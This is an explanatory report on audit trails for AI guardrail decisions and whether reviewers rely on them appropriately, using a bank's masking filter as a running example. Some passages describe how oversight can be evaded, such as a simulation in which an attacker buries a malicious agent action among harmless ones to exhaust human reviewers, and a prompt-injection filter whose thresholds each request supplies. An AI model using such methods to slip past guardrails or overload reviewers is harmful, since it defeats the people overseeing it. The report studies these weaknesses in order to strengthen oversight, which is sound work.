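# Audit Trails for AI Guardrail Decisions and Whether Reviewers Trust the Verdicts

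## What a guardrail decides and what a record of the decision contains

A guardrail is a filter that checks the text going into an AI model, the text coming out, or an action the model is about to take. It can allow the item, block it, change it, reroute it or escalate it to a person, and this decision is called its verdict. Companies put guardrails around chatbots and around AI agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools such as a database or an e-mail account. Typical targets are requests for malware, leaks of personal data and unauthorised payments.

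Guardrails issue verdicts automatically, and people decide what to do with them. Reviewers, such as content moderators and security analysts, check individual verdicts. Operators are the people or organisations that run or depend on the system and can change the guardrail's settings or replace it. Both often see a verdict without seeing how the guardrail reached it. The usual proposed remedy is an audit trail, a record from which someone can later reconstruct what was decided, on what input, under which rule and version, and by whom. Few researchers have directly tested whether such records lead people to trust a guardrail when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

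Suppose a bank runs a support assistant built on a language model, and a customer writes, "The payment I asked about under 4027719358 still hasn't arrived." A filter treats the ten digits as a bank account number and replaces them with a placeholder before the message reaches the assistant. Because the filter's score was middling, the message also goes to a reviewer. The digits may well be an account number, but they may instead be the reference number of an earlier complaint, which the assistant can no longer look up. That would be a mild false block (a guardrail's refusal or restriction of a legitimate request).

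### Where the filter sits

The bank's filter sits in front of the model. A second filter could read the assistant's reply before the customer sees it, and a third could check any action the assistant tries to take, such as issuing a refund. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a check of this third kind, called a "policy decision point". Before running any tool, the agent's software sends the call to this service, which evaluates it against rules the organisation wrote and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or require a human's approval.

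A filter's position limits what it can catch. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a configurable filter called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, its personal-data filter evaluates prompts and responses, but not the arguments a model writes into a tool call or the results a tool returns. Suppose the bank's assistant fetched an account number from a database and passed it to a tool that writes a file. The filter would not mask the number, even though an operator looking at the settings page would see masking switched on.

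Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the safety checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

### Rules, classifiers and models that read a policy

The simplest guardrails apply fixed rules. A rule can be a text pattern, such as "ten digits in a row", and AWS lets customers write their own. A rule engine such as Open Policy Agent can also check actions against conditions like "refunds above 200 dollars need approval". Anyone can identify the rule that matched, but a pattern for ten digits cannot distinguish a ten-digit account number from a ten-digit complaint reference.

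A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a score, which the guardrail compares with a threshold. AWS's built-in detection of personal data is a machine-learned filter that uses context, because the same string of digits may be a user ID in one sentence and an encryption key in another. Anthropic's checks are also of this type. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model to do a safeguarded biology task or when that model produces a harmful output.

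A guardrail's score may not determine its verdict by itself. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text to hijack a model. The filter nominally sends an item to review at a score of 0.36 and blocks it at 0.49. In the audited software, however, each request supplies its own thresholds, and three other mechanisms can change the outcome. Two of them raise an item to review on other grounds. The third is a component designed to inspect responses, but it actually reads the first 100 characters of the input and changes an "allow" to a denial when it fires. An item could therefore score 0.30, below both thresholds, and be denied.

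The third approach is to give a language model the written policy along with the content and ask for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that do this and return their reasoning with the verdict. OpenAI contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which aren't given the policy and have to infer it from examples that people labelled under it. Because the new models are given the policy, a reviewer can at least ask them which clause a message broke, and an operator can rewrite the policy without retraining anything. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning models are slow and expensive to run on all content. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and uses a reasoning model only on the content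 they flag.

Suppliers package guardrails differently, which affects how much an operator can record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in operation, compares four suppliers. AWS sells a configurable layer, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers call themselves, Google exposes four harm categories with adjustable thresholds, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and reports the result. Some services also withhold the score, so operators cannot log it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that certain commercial interfaces return no probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute standard accuracy measures for them.

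### The possible outcomes, and the ones a user can miss

A guardrail can allow an item, block it, redact part of it, rewrite it, switch the request to a weaker model, or ask a person. Many products also offer a mode that only detects. Users generally notice a block because they get a refusal instead of an answer, but automated systems may not. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, maintains testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that when a safety classifier declines a test question, the model typically scores zero by default, as if it had tried and failed.

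Redaction is easier to miss. The bank's customer sees his own message as he typed it and may only find it odd that the assistant asks for a reference number he has already given. When a guardrail rewrites a prompt, the model answers a different prompt from the one the user wrote, and the answer may not reveal the change. François and colleagues list prompt-rewriting among the safety mechanisms that suppliers build into closed models.

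When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model may answer instead. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity may go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests may go to Opus 5. Anthropic's own apps show a notice of the switch and label which model answered. Developers who use the API get the same information as data fields, but their users learn of the switch only if the developer tells them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response in which the switch happens carries a marker at the handoff, but that for about an hour afterwards, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the weaker model without a marker, because no model declined anything. A program that only counts markers will miss those later turns, so it must also check which model served each turn.

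Detect-only modes can mislead people who read the log, rather than users. In the system that Shaw studied, an operator can set a role to "observe". The service then records a call that breaks the policy as "DENY" but lets it run, so users notice nothing. Someone who later reads the log may think the call was blocked if they skip the neighbouring field, which holds the decision that took effect.

### A bare record and a full one

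For the bank's message, a bare record would consist of a time and a verdict: "3 December 2026, 10:14:07, mask and review". An operator can use many such entries to count masks per day and notice a sudden jump. Nobody can tell from this entry whether the mask was right, which rule produced it, or whether the reviewer ever looked.

A full record of the same event might run as follows.

| Field | Entry in the bank's case | What someone can find out from it |
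|---|---|---|
| Time and verdict | 10:14:07, mask and send to a person | When the filter acted, and how |
| Input, or its hash | Keyed hash of the message | Whether a text produced later is the one the filter read |
| Rule matched | "Bank account number" | Which part of the policy to argue about |
| Versions | Policy 12, classifier 3.4 | Whether the same message would meet the same rules today |
| Score and thresholds | 0.62; mask from 0.50, skip review from 0.80 | How close the call was, and why a person saw it |
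| Text before | "…under 4027719358 still hasn't arrived" | What the customer wrote |
| Text after | "…under {BANK_ACCOUNT_NUMBER} still hasn't arrived" | What the assistant had to work with |
| Sources read | The message only | That the filter never consulted the complaints register |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Mask removed at 10:22; the digits match an open complaint | Who overruled the filter, and on what grounds |

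The two text rows form the transformation log, the part of an audit trail that records how the guardrail changed the content. The row on sources records provenance, the origin of the inputs, evidence and steps behind a verdict. Here it shows that the mistake happened because the filter processed only the message, and the message alone doesn't show that the number belongs to a complaint.

Existing designs include some of these fields and omit others. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a common format with ten compulsory fields, including an identifier, the type of decision, the output, the time, and whether a human overrode the result. The input, the rule and the policy version belong to fuller tiers intended for riskier decisions, so an entry can satisfy the format and still be fairly close to the bare record. When someone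 overrides an automated decision, the entry must also contain the original output, the new one, the person's pseudonym and a reason.

ai-tool-guard is a software library that checks agents' tool calls. Its *Decision Records* documentation lists twelve fields, including the verdict, the rules that matched and a readable reason. No field holds the version of the rules or the arguments of the call. One field holds the names of redacted items, but the library provides the record before it filters the tool's output. A log written at that point, as in the documentation's own example, therefore omits the redactions.

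The table includes the threshold because the same score can lead to different verdicts under different thresholds. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) makes this point about a system whose operators can raise or lower the threshold for human review without changing the model. If the bank moves its masking threshold to 0.70 in January, the verdict on a December score of 0.62 will look like a malfunction to anyone who doesn't know the old threshold.

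Sources matter most when the verdict rests on evidence beyond the text. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate patient care, stores a hash of the context the agent saw, a list of evidence items with their origin and strength, and the policies that applied.

A filter that hides account numbers does little good if the log keeps the original text. Once a customer turns on the relevant logs in AWS's product, they hold the unmodified request by default, whatever the guardrail did, and the diagnostic output contains the original value that the filter matched. *PerceptFence* (2026), a filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, instead logs details of each decision without the raw text. This protects the user, but a later reviewer can't see the text that the filter checked.

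Solozobov recommends a compromise, storing a cryptographic hash in place of personal data. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It can be used to check whether a candidate text matches the original, but the original cannot be read back from it. Hashing protects short numbers less well, because a computer can try all ten billion combinations of ten digits against an ordinary hash. The bank's record therefore uses a hash that depends on a secret key. If an operator removes something from the log, it helps to note the removal there. The format in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* includes lists of the fields that the software erased or masked, so a reader knows where information is missing.

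The last row, on the reviewer, is the one that designs most often reduce to a yes or no. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a fuller example, a demonstration record about which part of a machine had failed. The reviewer first rejects an argument because its source excludes this machine's serial number, then adds new evidence that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The system's score for "sensor" falls from 0.907 to −1.016 while the score for "linkage" stays at 0.839, and the reviewer approves the linkage label. A later reader can disagree with any single step, which a record of only yes or no would not allow.

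### Words for what people do with a verdict

Appropriate reliance means following the verdict when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A reviewer who leaves the mask on the complaint number shows over-reliance, which is following a wrong verdict. Unmasking a genuine account number would be under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. Both terms describe the result, whatever its cause. One possible cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. Another influence is alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many warnings, especially false ones. It can contribute to either error, since a tired reviewer may approve every mask or dismiss every one.

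An override is a decision against a verdict, made through a channel the system provides, such as a button marked "remove mask". A workaround gets the work done while avoiding the filter or the official procedure. For example, staff at the bank might tell customers to put a space after every third digit so the pattern no longer matches. An override leaves an entry in the guardrail's log, while a workaround usually leaves either nothing or an ordinary-looking "allow".

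A shadow rule is an unofficial exception, threshold or habit that governs decisions in practice but is missing from the written policy. Suppose reviewers notice that complaint references start with 40 and begin to unmask all such numbers on sight. This habit may be more accurate than policy 12, but an auditor who compares the decisions with that policy will find a pattern that no written rule explains, and reviewers will unmask the first real account number that starts with 40. Solozobov describes a related problem, "override accumulation", in which people intervene so routinely that reviewers of the system stop noticing the interventions.

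### Logged, explained, reproducible, correct

A decision can have any one of these four properties without the others, though people tend to assume they occur together.

The bare record contains a decision but no explanation for it. Logging a decision also doesn't establish that it had an effect. Shaw deliberately crashed, froze and cut off parts of a decision service across 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A cautious client refuses the action in both situations, so the log can contain an "allow" for an action that never ran. Making the log tamper-evident exposes later changes to it but doesn't prevent this mismatch.

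A guardrail's explanation of its verdict can be missing, thin or irrelevant. Anthropic's interface returns a category and a sentence of explanation with a refusal, but the wording can change and both fields may be empty. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard returns far more text, but that text may not describe what actually produced the verdict. Ansari distinguishes showing a model's reasoning from showing it faithfully, and finds that current evidence does not establish that the reasoning shown is faithful. Solozobov makes a similar distinction for records in general. A log can hold the whole path to a decision when the system follows fixed rules, but for a neural network it can hold only the input, the output and the authority under which the system acted, not the internal reasons. The bank's filter could fluently explain why ten digits after the word "under" must be an account number without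 helping the customer.

A verdict is reproducible if running the recorded input again under the recorded settings gives the same result. Verdicts from fixed rules are easy to reproduce. *PerceptFence* repeats its transformations bit for bit, and Open Policy Agent can store the results of any function whose output might change, such as one that reads the clock, so that a replay uses the old values. But reproducibility doesn't make a verdict correct. A ten-digit pattern will wrongly mask the complaint reference every time, while a language model, whose verdicts can vary between runs, may correctly leave the reference alone on one run and mask it on the next.

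Whether the verdict is correct depends on a fact outside the filter, in this case whose number it is. The reviewer found the answer in the bank's complaints register, and the record is useful because it includes that source. No such register exists for whether a virology question is dangerous, so a reviewer of that verdict has to argue from the policy and from whatever is known about the person asking.

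## Theory: when it is reasonable to follow, check or ignore a filter

The bank's reviewer found the filter's mistake by opening the complaints register. Few organisations could do that for every verdict, so reviewers have to choose which verdicts to follow, check or ignore. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered the same problem with autopilots and cockpit alarms decades before language models had guardrails.

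### Misuse, disuse and trust that fits the machine

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation so much that people fail to notice its failures or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Both terms describe a pattern of work, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance can describe the response to a single verdict, but the underlying errors are much the same. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people left working with it. A bank would be doing this if it sent reviewers every case its classifier couldn't decide, without considering whether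 a person could decide it.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explained both errors partly through trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See stress that trust, an attitude, can occur without reliance, a behaviour, and vice versa. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

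They used "calibration" for the match between someone's trust and what the machine can do. "Resolution" is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A reviewer's trust has poor resolution if it is only slightly higher for a filter that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right 60% of the time. "Specificity" means that trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The bank's reviewers might trust the filter on card numbers and doubt it on ten-digit strings, or become more careful for a week after a policy update. They can't develop that kind of trust from a record that contains only times and verdicts.

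Trust also depends on how a machine fails. Lee and See report that trust tends to reflect an automated system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. In theory, this favours reproducible verdicts, since reviewers can learn to work around an error that recurs in the same circumstances. But people who stop using a machine also stop seeing how it performs, so their distrust can outlast the fault. An operator who turns a guardrail off loses this evidence, while one who switches it to a detect-only mode can keep comparing its verdicts with what happened.

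### Acting on a flag and relying on silence

A filter that flags some requests also gives information about the requests it doesn't flag. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies by leaving the engine alone while the warning is off. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "appropriate reliance", so "relying on silence" is a clearer name for it here.

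In principle, false flags should make people less likely to act on flags, and missed dangers should make them less likely to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of safety, but people adjust less neatly than this. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adapted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment.

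### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a guardrail screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right. This share, about 8.7%, is called the positive predictive value. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds, because the danger is so rare. They add that operators therefore respond to warnings slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where few alarms would precede a real collision.

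Only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged requests are harmful, about one in 19,800. So it can be reasonable to doubt nearly every flag from this filter and still let unflagged requests through without checking them. The flags are still useful, since a flagged request is 87 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random.

Making the filter more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught every harmful request, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting false flags from 1% of harmless requests to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. The share would also reach 49% if the unchanged filter moved to a service where 1% of requests were harmful. A reviewer who changes jobs therefore can't assume that flags will be right as often as before, even if the software is identical.

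A reviewer who dismisses every flag will be right 91% of the time, and will let through 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Overall accuracy hides this failure, because allowing all million requests is right 99.9% of the time, while following the filter is right only 99.0% of the time. Experience may not correct the habit, because the reviewer dismisses more than ten harmless requests for every harmful one, and nobody may ever report the damage the harmful one causes.

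### When checking pays

Whether a reviewer should follow, check or ignore a flag depends on the expected loss from each choice. We assume for now that a check always reveals the truth, so the only loss from checking is the reviewer's time. The expected loss from ignoring a flag is 0.087 times the loss from a miss, and the expected loss from following it without checking is 0.913 times the loss from a false block. Checking is therefore better than ignoring when a miss is more than about 11.5 times as bad as the time lost to a check, and better than following when a false block is more than about 1.1 times as bad as that lost time.

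The table works this out for all 10,940 flags, in dollars, if one check costs 2 dollars.

| Cost of one miss | Cost of one false block | Ignore all | Follow all | Check all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 475,000 | 49,950 | 21,880 | Check |
| 500 | 1 | 475,000 | 9,990 | 21,880 | Follow |
| 20 | 5 | 19,000 | 49,950 | 21,880 | Ignore |

The filter is the same in every row. An outsider who saw reviewers dismiss all its flags couldn't tell from that alone whether they were careless or had a sensible view of the stakes.

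These sums also leave out the fact that the consequences fall on different people. The reviewer spends time on a check, a customer suffers the false block, and a miss may harm someone neither of them knows. A reviewer may therefore not think it worth the effort to check flags that the organisation would want checked. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on appropriate reliance, reports that people over-rely less when a mistake would matter to them, as with an unprofessional e-mail to their boss, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet.

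### Attention as a limited supply

The sums above also assume that the five-hundredth check is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption in a model of people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of stopping a dangerous action that the guardrail has escalated. After ℓ reviews it is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

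where C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. By the 65th, reliability has fallen to its floor of 20%, where four in five dangerous actions get approved.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, after labelling each as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. The simulated guardrail escalated every action above a threshold and allowed the others. A dangerous action could get through if either the guardrail or a tired reviewer allowed it. When the threshold is lowered, the guardrail misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer misses more.

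| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds of actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guardrail that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guardrail escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

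These results are simulated, and Turan says they follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The curve is too generous in assuming that the reviewer starts out perfect, and too harsh in leaving out recovery after a break. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, compared with one request in a thousand in the example above, so an operator shouldn't copy the 64% or the 72%. The more modest claim that each needless escalation can make the next review worse seems likely to hold for many plausible curves.

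Fatigue also changes when checking is worthwhile. If tired reviewers catch only one harmful request in five, checking is better than ignoring the filter only when a miss is worse than doing about 58 checks, instead of 11.5.

Rest might restore attention within a day, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a slower decline. This position paper, which draws on research from several fields, argues that extended use of AI erodes the critical thinking and specialist skill that oversight needs, because people practise them less. If this is right, an operator can't fix the problem just by hiring enough reviewers to keep queues short.

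### When a record should help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI says that a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI also highlights its path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes much less effort than solving the maze, so the person needs to solve only the mazes where the highlighted path fails.

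Most explanations don't work like this. An AI that judges whether a hotel review is fake may highlight the words that most influenced it, but the highlights don't show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. Fok and Weld think it largely doesn't matter whether such an explanation describes the model's reasoning faithfully, because even a faithful explanation may give people no way to check the answer. They compared 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did better even without explanations. This fits the theory well, though Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification.

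For the bank's reviewer, a note that the word "under" raised the filter's score would be like the highlighted words in the hotel review, and a link to the matching entry in the complaints register would be like the highlighted path through the maze. A match in the register settles that the digits are a complaint number, as a valid path proves that the maze has a solution. But the lack of a match leaves open whether the digits belong to an account, just as a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

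A better record can change what people should do about a filter's flags even if the filter is no more accurate. In the last row of the cost table, where a miss costs 20 dollars and a check costs 2 dollars, ignoring every flag was cheapest, at 19,000 dollars. If a better record cuts the cost of a check to 50 cents, checking every flag costs 5,470 dollars, and ignoring them is no longer reasonable.

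Records can also show reviewers which flags are worth checking, even if each check costs the same. Suppose two rules produced the 10,940 flags, and past decisions in the log show that rule A's 1,900 flags were right 40% of the time and rule B's 9,040 were right 2% of the time. At 2 dollars a check, reviewers should check A's flags and ignore B's, for a total cost of about 7,600 dollars. This applies Lee and See's idea of specificity. They recommend showing operators a machine's past performance and how it depends on the situation. Sorting flags this way requires a log that names the rule behind each flag and a reliable way to find out later which flags were right.

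None of this works if the filter's mistakes have no pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) notes that when errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the machine. The bank's error is systematic, so reviewers can learn to look for it.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases. A list of the features that drove a score may help an engineer find out why a filter fails on a class of messages, even if it doesn't help a reviewer judge a single message.

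### When a record merely persuades

A record may also raise people's trust without helping them check anything. Lee and See describe research in which trust depended on surface features that had no obvious link to a system's abilities. People found websites more credible when they responded quickly, listed a physical address and included photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A policy number, a score to two decimal places and a cryptographic hash make a guardrail log look similarly precise, but they would be there even if the verdict were wrong.

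A fluent reason may have the same effect. Fok and Weld cite evidence that adding an explanation can increase trust, in one case regardless of its quality. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Mitchell and colleagues add that some users take fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer is accurate.

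If an audit record makes verdicts easier to check, people should accept more of the right ones and overrule more of the wrong ones. If it persuades people instead, they should accept more of both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, explanations made people follow advice more, and the increase didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Most advice is right in many settings, so persuasion can still raise overall accuracy, and an organisation that looks only at accuracy could mistake persuasion for better judgement.

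Persuasion can sometimes help. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesizes that supporting explanations are useful when a person's trust is too low, because they reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. If so, the same explanation could help a reviewer who has just seen ten false flags but mislead one who has just seen ten correct ones.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers need separate measures for right and wrong verdicts. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide without advice, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They compute two shares from the cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's advice.

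Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each.

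Suppose three reviewers who partly know the policy each judge the same 100 messages before seeing the filter's verdicts. Each reviewer is right on 70 messages, and the filter is right on 80. Each reviewer's first answer matches the filter's verdict on 70 messages, of which both get 60 right and 10 wrong, and the reviewer keeps those answers. On the 30 messages where they disagree, the filter is right on 20 and the reviewer on 10.

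| Reviewer | Switches to a right verdict (of 20) | Switches to a wrong verdict (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Final agreement with the filter | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 3 | 60% | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | 25% | 0% | 85% | 65% |
| Carla | 20 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Ana and Ben agree with the filter equally often and change their minds equally often, but Ana mostly switches to the filter's verdict when she should, while Ben mostly does so when he shouldn't. Carla has the highest accuracy, but she accepts every verdict, so the bank would get the same result without her. Under a stricter standard from Schemmer and colleagues, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Ana would have met it with two more correct switches. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which eight reported agreement rates and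 eight reported how often people switched. They conclude that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

RAIR and RSR have to be reported together because a design change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

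Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring reliance directly. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to advice about fake hotel reviews, RAIR rose from 30% to 39% while average trust barely changed, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that questionnaire answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence also tended to report lower reliance on the AI. An operator who judged an audit trail by trust scores might therefore rate it lower because it got reviewers to look at the evidence.

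The measures leave out cases where the person and the filter make the same mistake, such as the 10 in the example, though a record that points to the complaints register could help there too. They also need a correct answer to score against, which may depend on who is judging. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in the roles of three different reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

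The need for an initial decision is a bigger obstacle outside the laboratory. A reviewer who opens a queue of flagged messages already knows the filter's verdict on each one, so the bank can't tell from an ordinary override log what the reviewer would have decided alone. The bank could find out by mixing unflagged messages into a sample of the queue and hiding the verdicts until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

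## Experiments on explanations for content moderators

Content moderators do much the same work as the bank's reviewer. Software flags a post, and they decide whether it breaks the platform's rules. Several research groups have used this task to test whether an explanation beside the flag helps, though most of their participants were recruited online for a short job rather than working moderators.

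### Professional moderators at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat in three settings. The moderators saw only the post in the first setting, the post and the policy rule it supposedly broke in the second, and the post with tags on the relevant words in the third. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the policy text would describe dehumanising speech in general terms. The tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

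Each moderator judged 800 posts in each setting, 2,400 in all, and never saw the same post twice. The order of the settings varied between moderators, and every batch of posts appeared in every setting, so an easy batch couldn't favour one kind of explanation.

| | Policy text | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
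| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds per post, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or about 35 minutes in eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing. The policy text saved no time, presumably because experienced moderators already know the policy. 84% of moderators said they preferred the tags. The three who became slower with tags had all started with that setting, while they were still getting used to posts unlike their usual ones.

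Accuracy didn't change significantly with either explanation. Overall accuracy is a crude measure here, because a moderator who called every post a violation would have scored 90%. The best moderator scored 92% without explanations.

Calabrese and colleagues therefore also analysed separately the posts with wrong explanations, a fifth of the total. Half of these posts broke no rule, so a moderator who trusted the explanation would have wrongly removed them. The other half did break a rule, but the explanation gave the wrong reason, so trusting it still led to the right verdict. Only the posts that broke no rule show whether moderators follow a wrong verdict. Moderators' accuracy on those posts didn't change significantly, and with about 2,000 such judgements per setting, the experiment would probably have revealed a large effect.

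This is encouraging, but the explanations were much better than software could produce at the time. They came from human annotations, and the researchers edited the wrong ones to make them plausible. The best model for producing such tags scored only 53% on F1, which penalizes both missed and spurious tags. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use the model because they wanted to know what a good explanation could achieve.

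Even so, moderators complained about the errors and said they still had to read the whole post for context. They also said their doubts in ordinary work usually come from slang, unfamiliar symbols or missing cultural knowledge. A tag can point to an unfamiliar word without explaining it.

### When a model writes the explanation

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which language models summarise evidence for reviewers and draft explanations based on the policy. These explanations are likely to be wrong most often on difficult posts, where reviewers most need help.

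*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. The researchers asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and choose one of four responses, from allowing a post to blocking it. Everyone judged the same 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The workers saw either no explanation, the name of the targeted group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or one written by the researchers. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

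| Explanation | Easy | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 61.8 |
| Targeted group only | 81.5 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| Written by the researchers | 84.4 | 51.3 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

GPT-3.5's explanations did not improve workers' accuracy overall. They were correct for every easy post but only six of the ten subtly toxic ones. One that it got wrong was a joke that a dating site and a family-history site are the same website in Alabama, which implies that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 40% of the workers who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who read none. On another post, which denied that a transgender woman was a woman, GPT-3.5 identified the prejudice,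 and accuracy rose from 40% to 60%.

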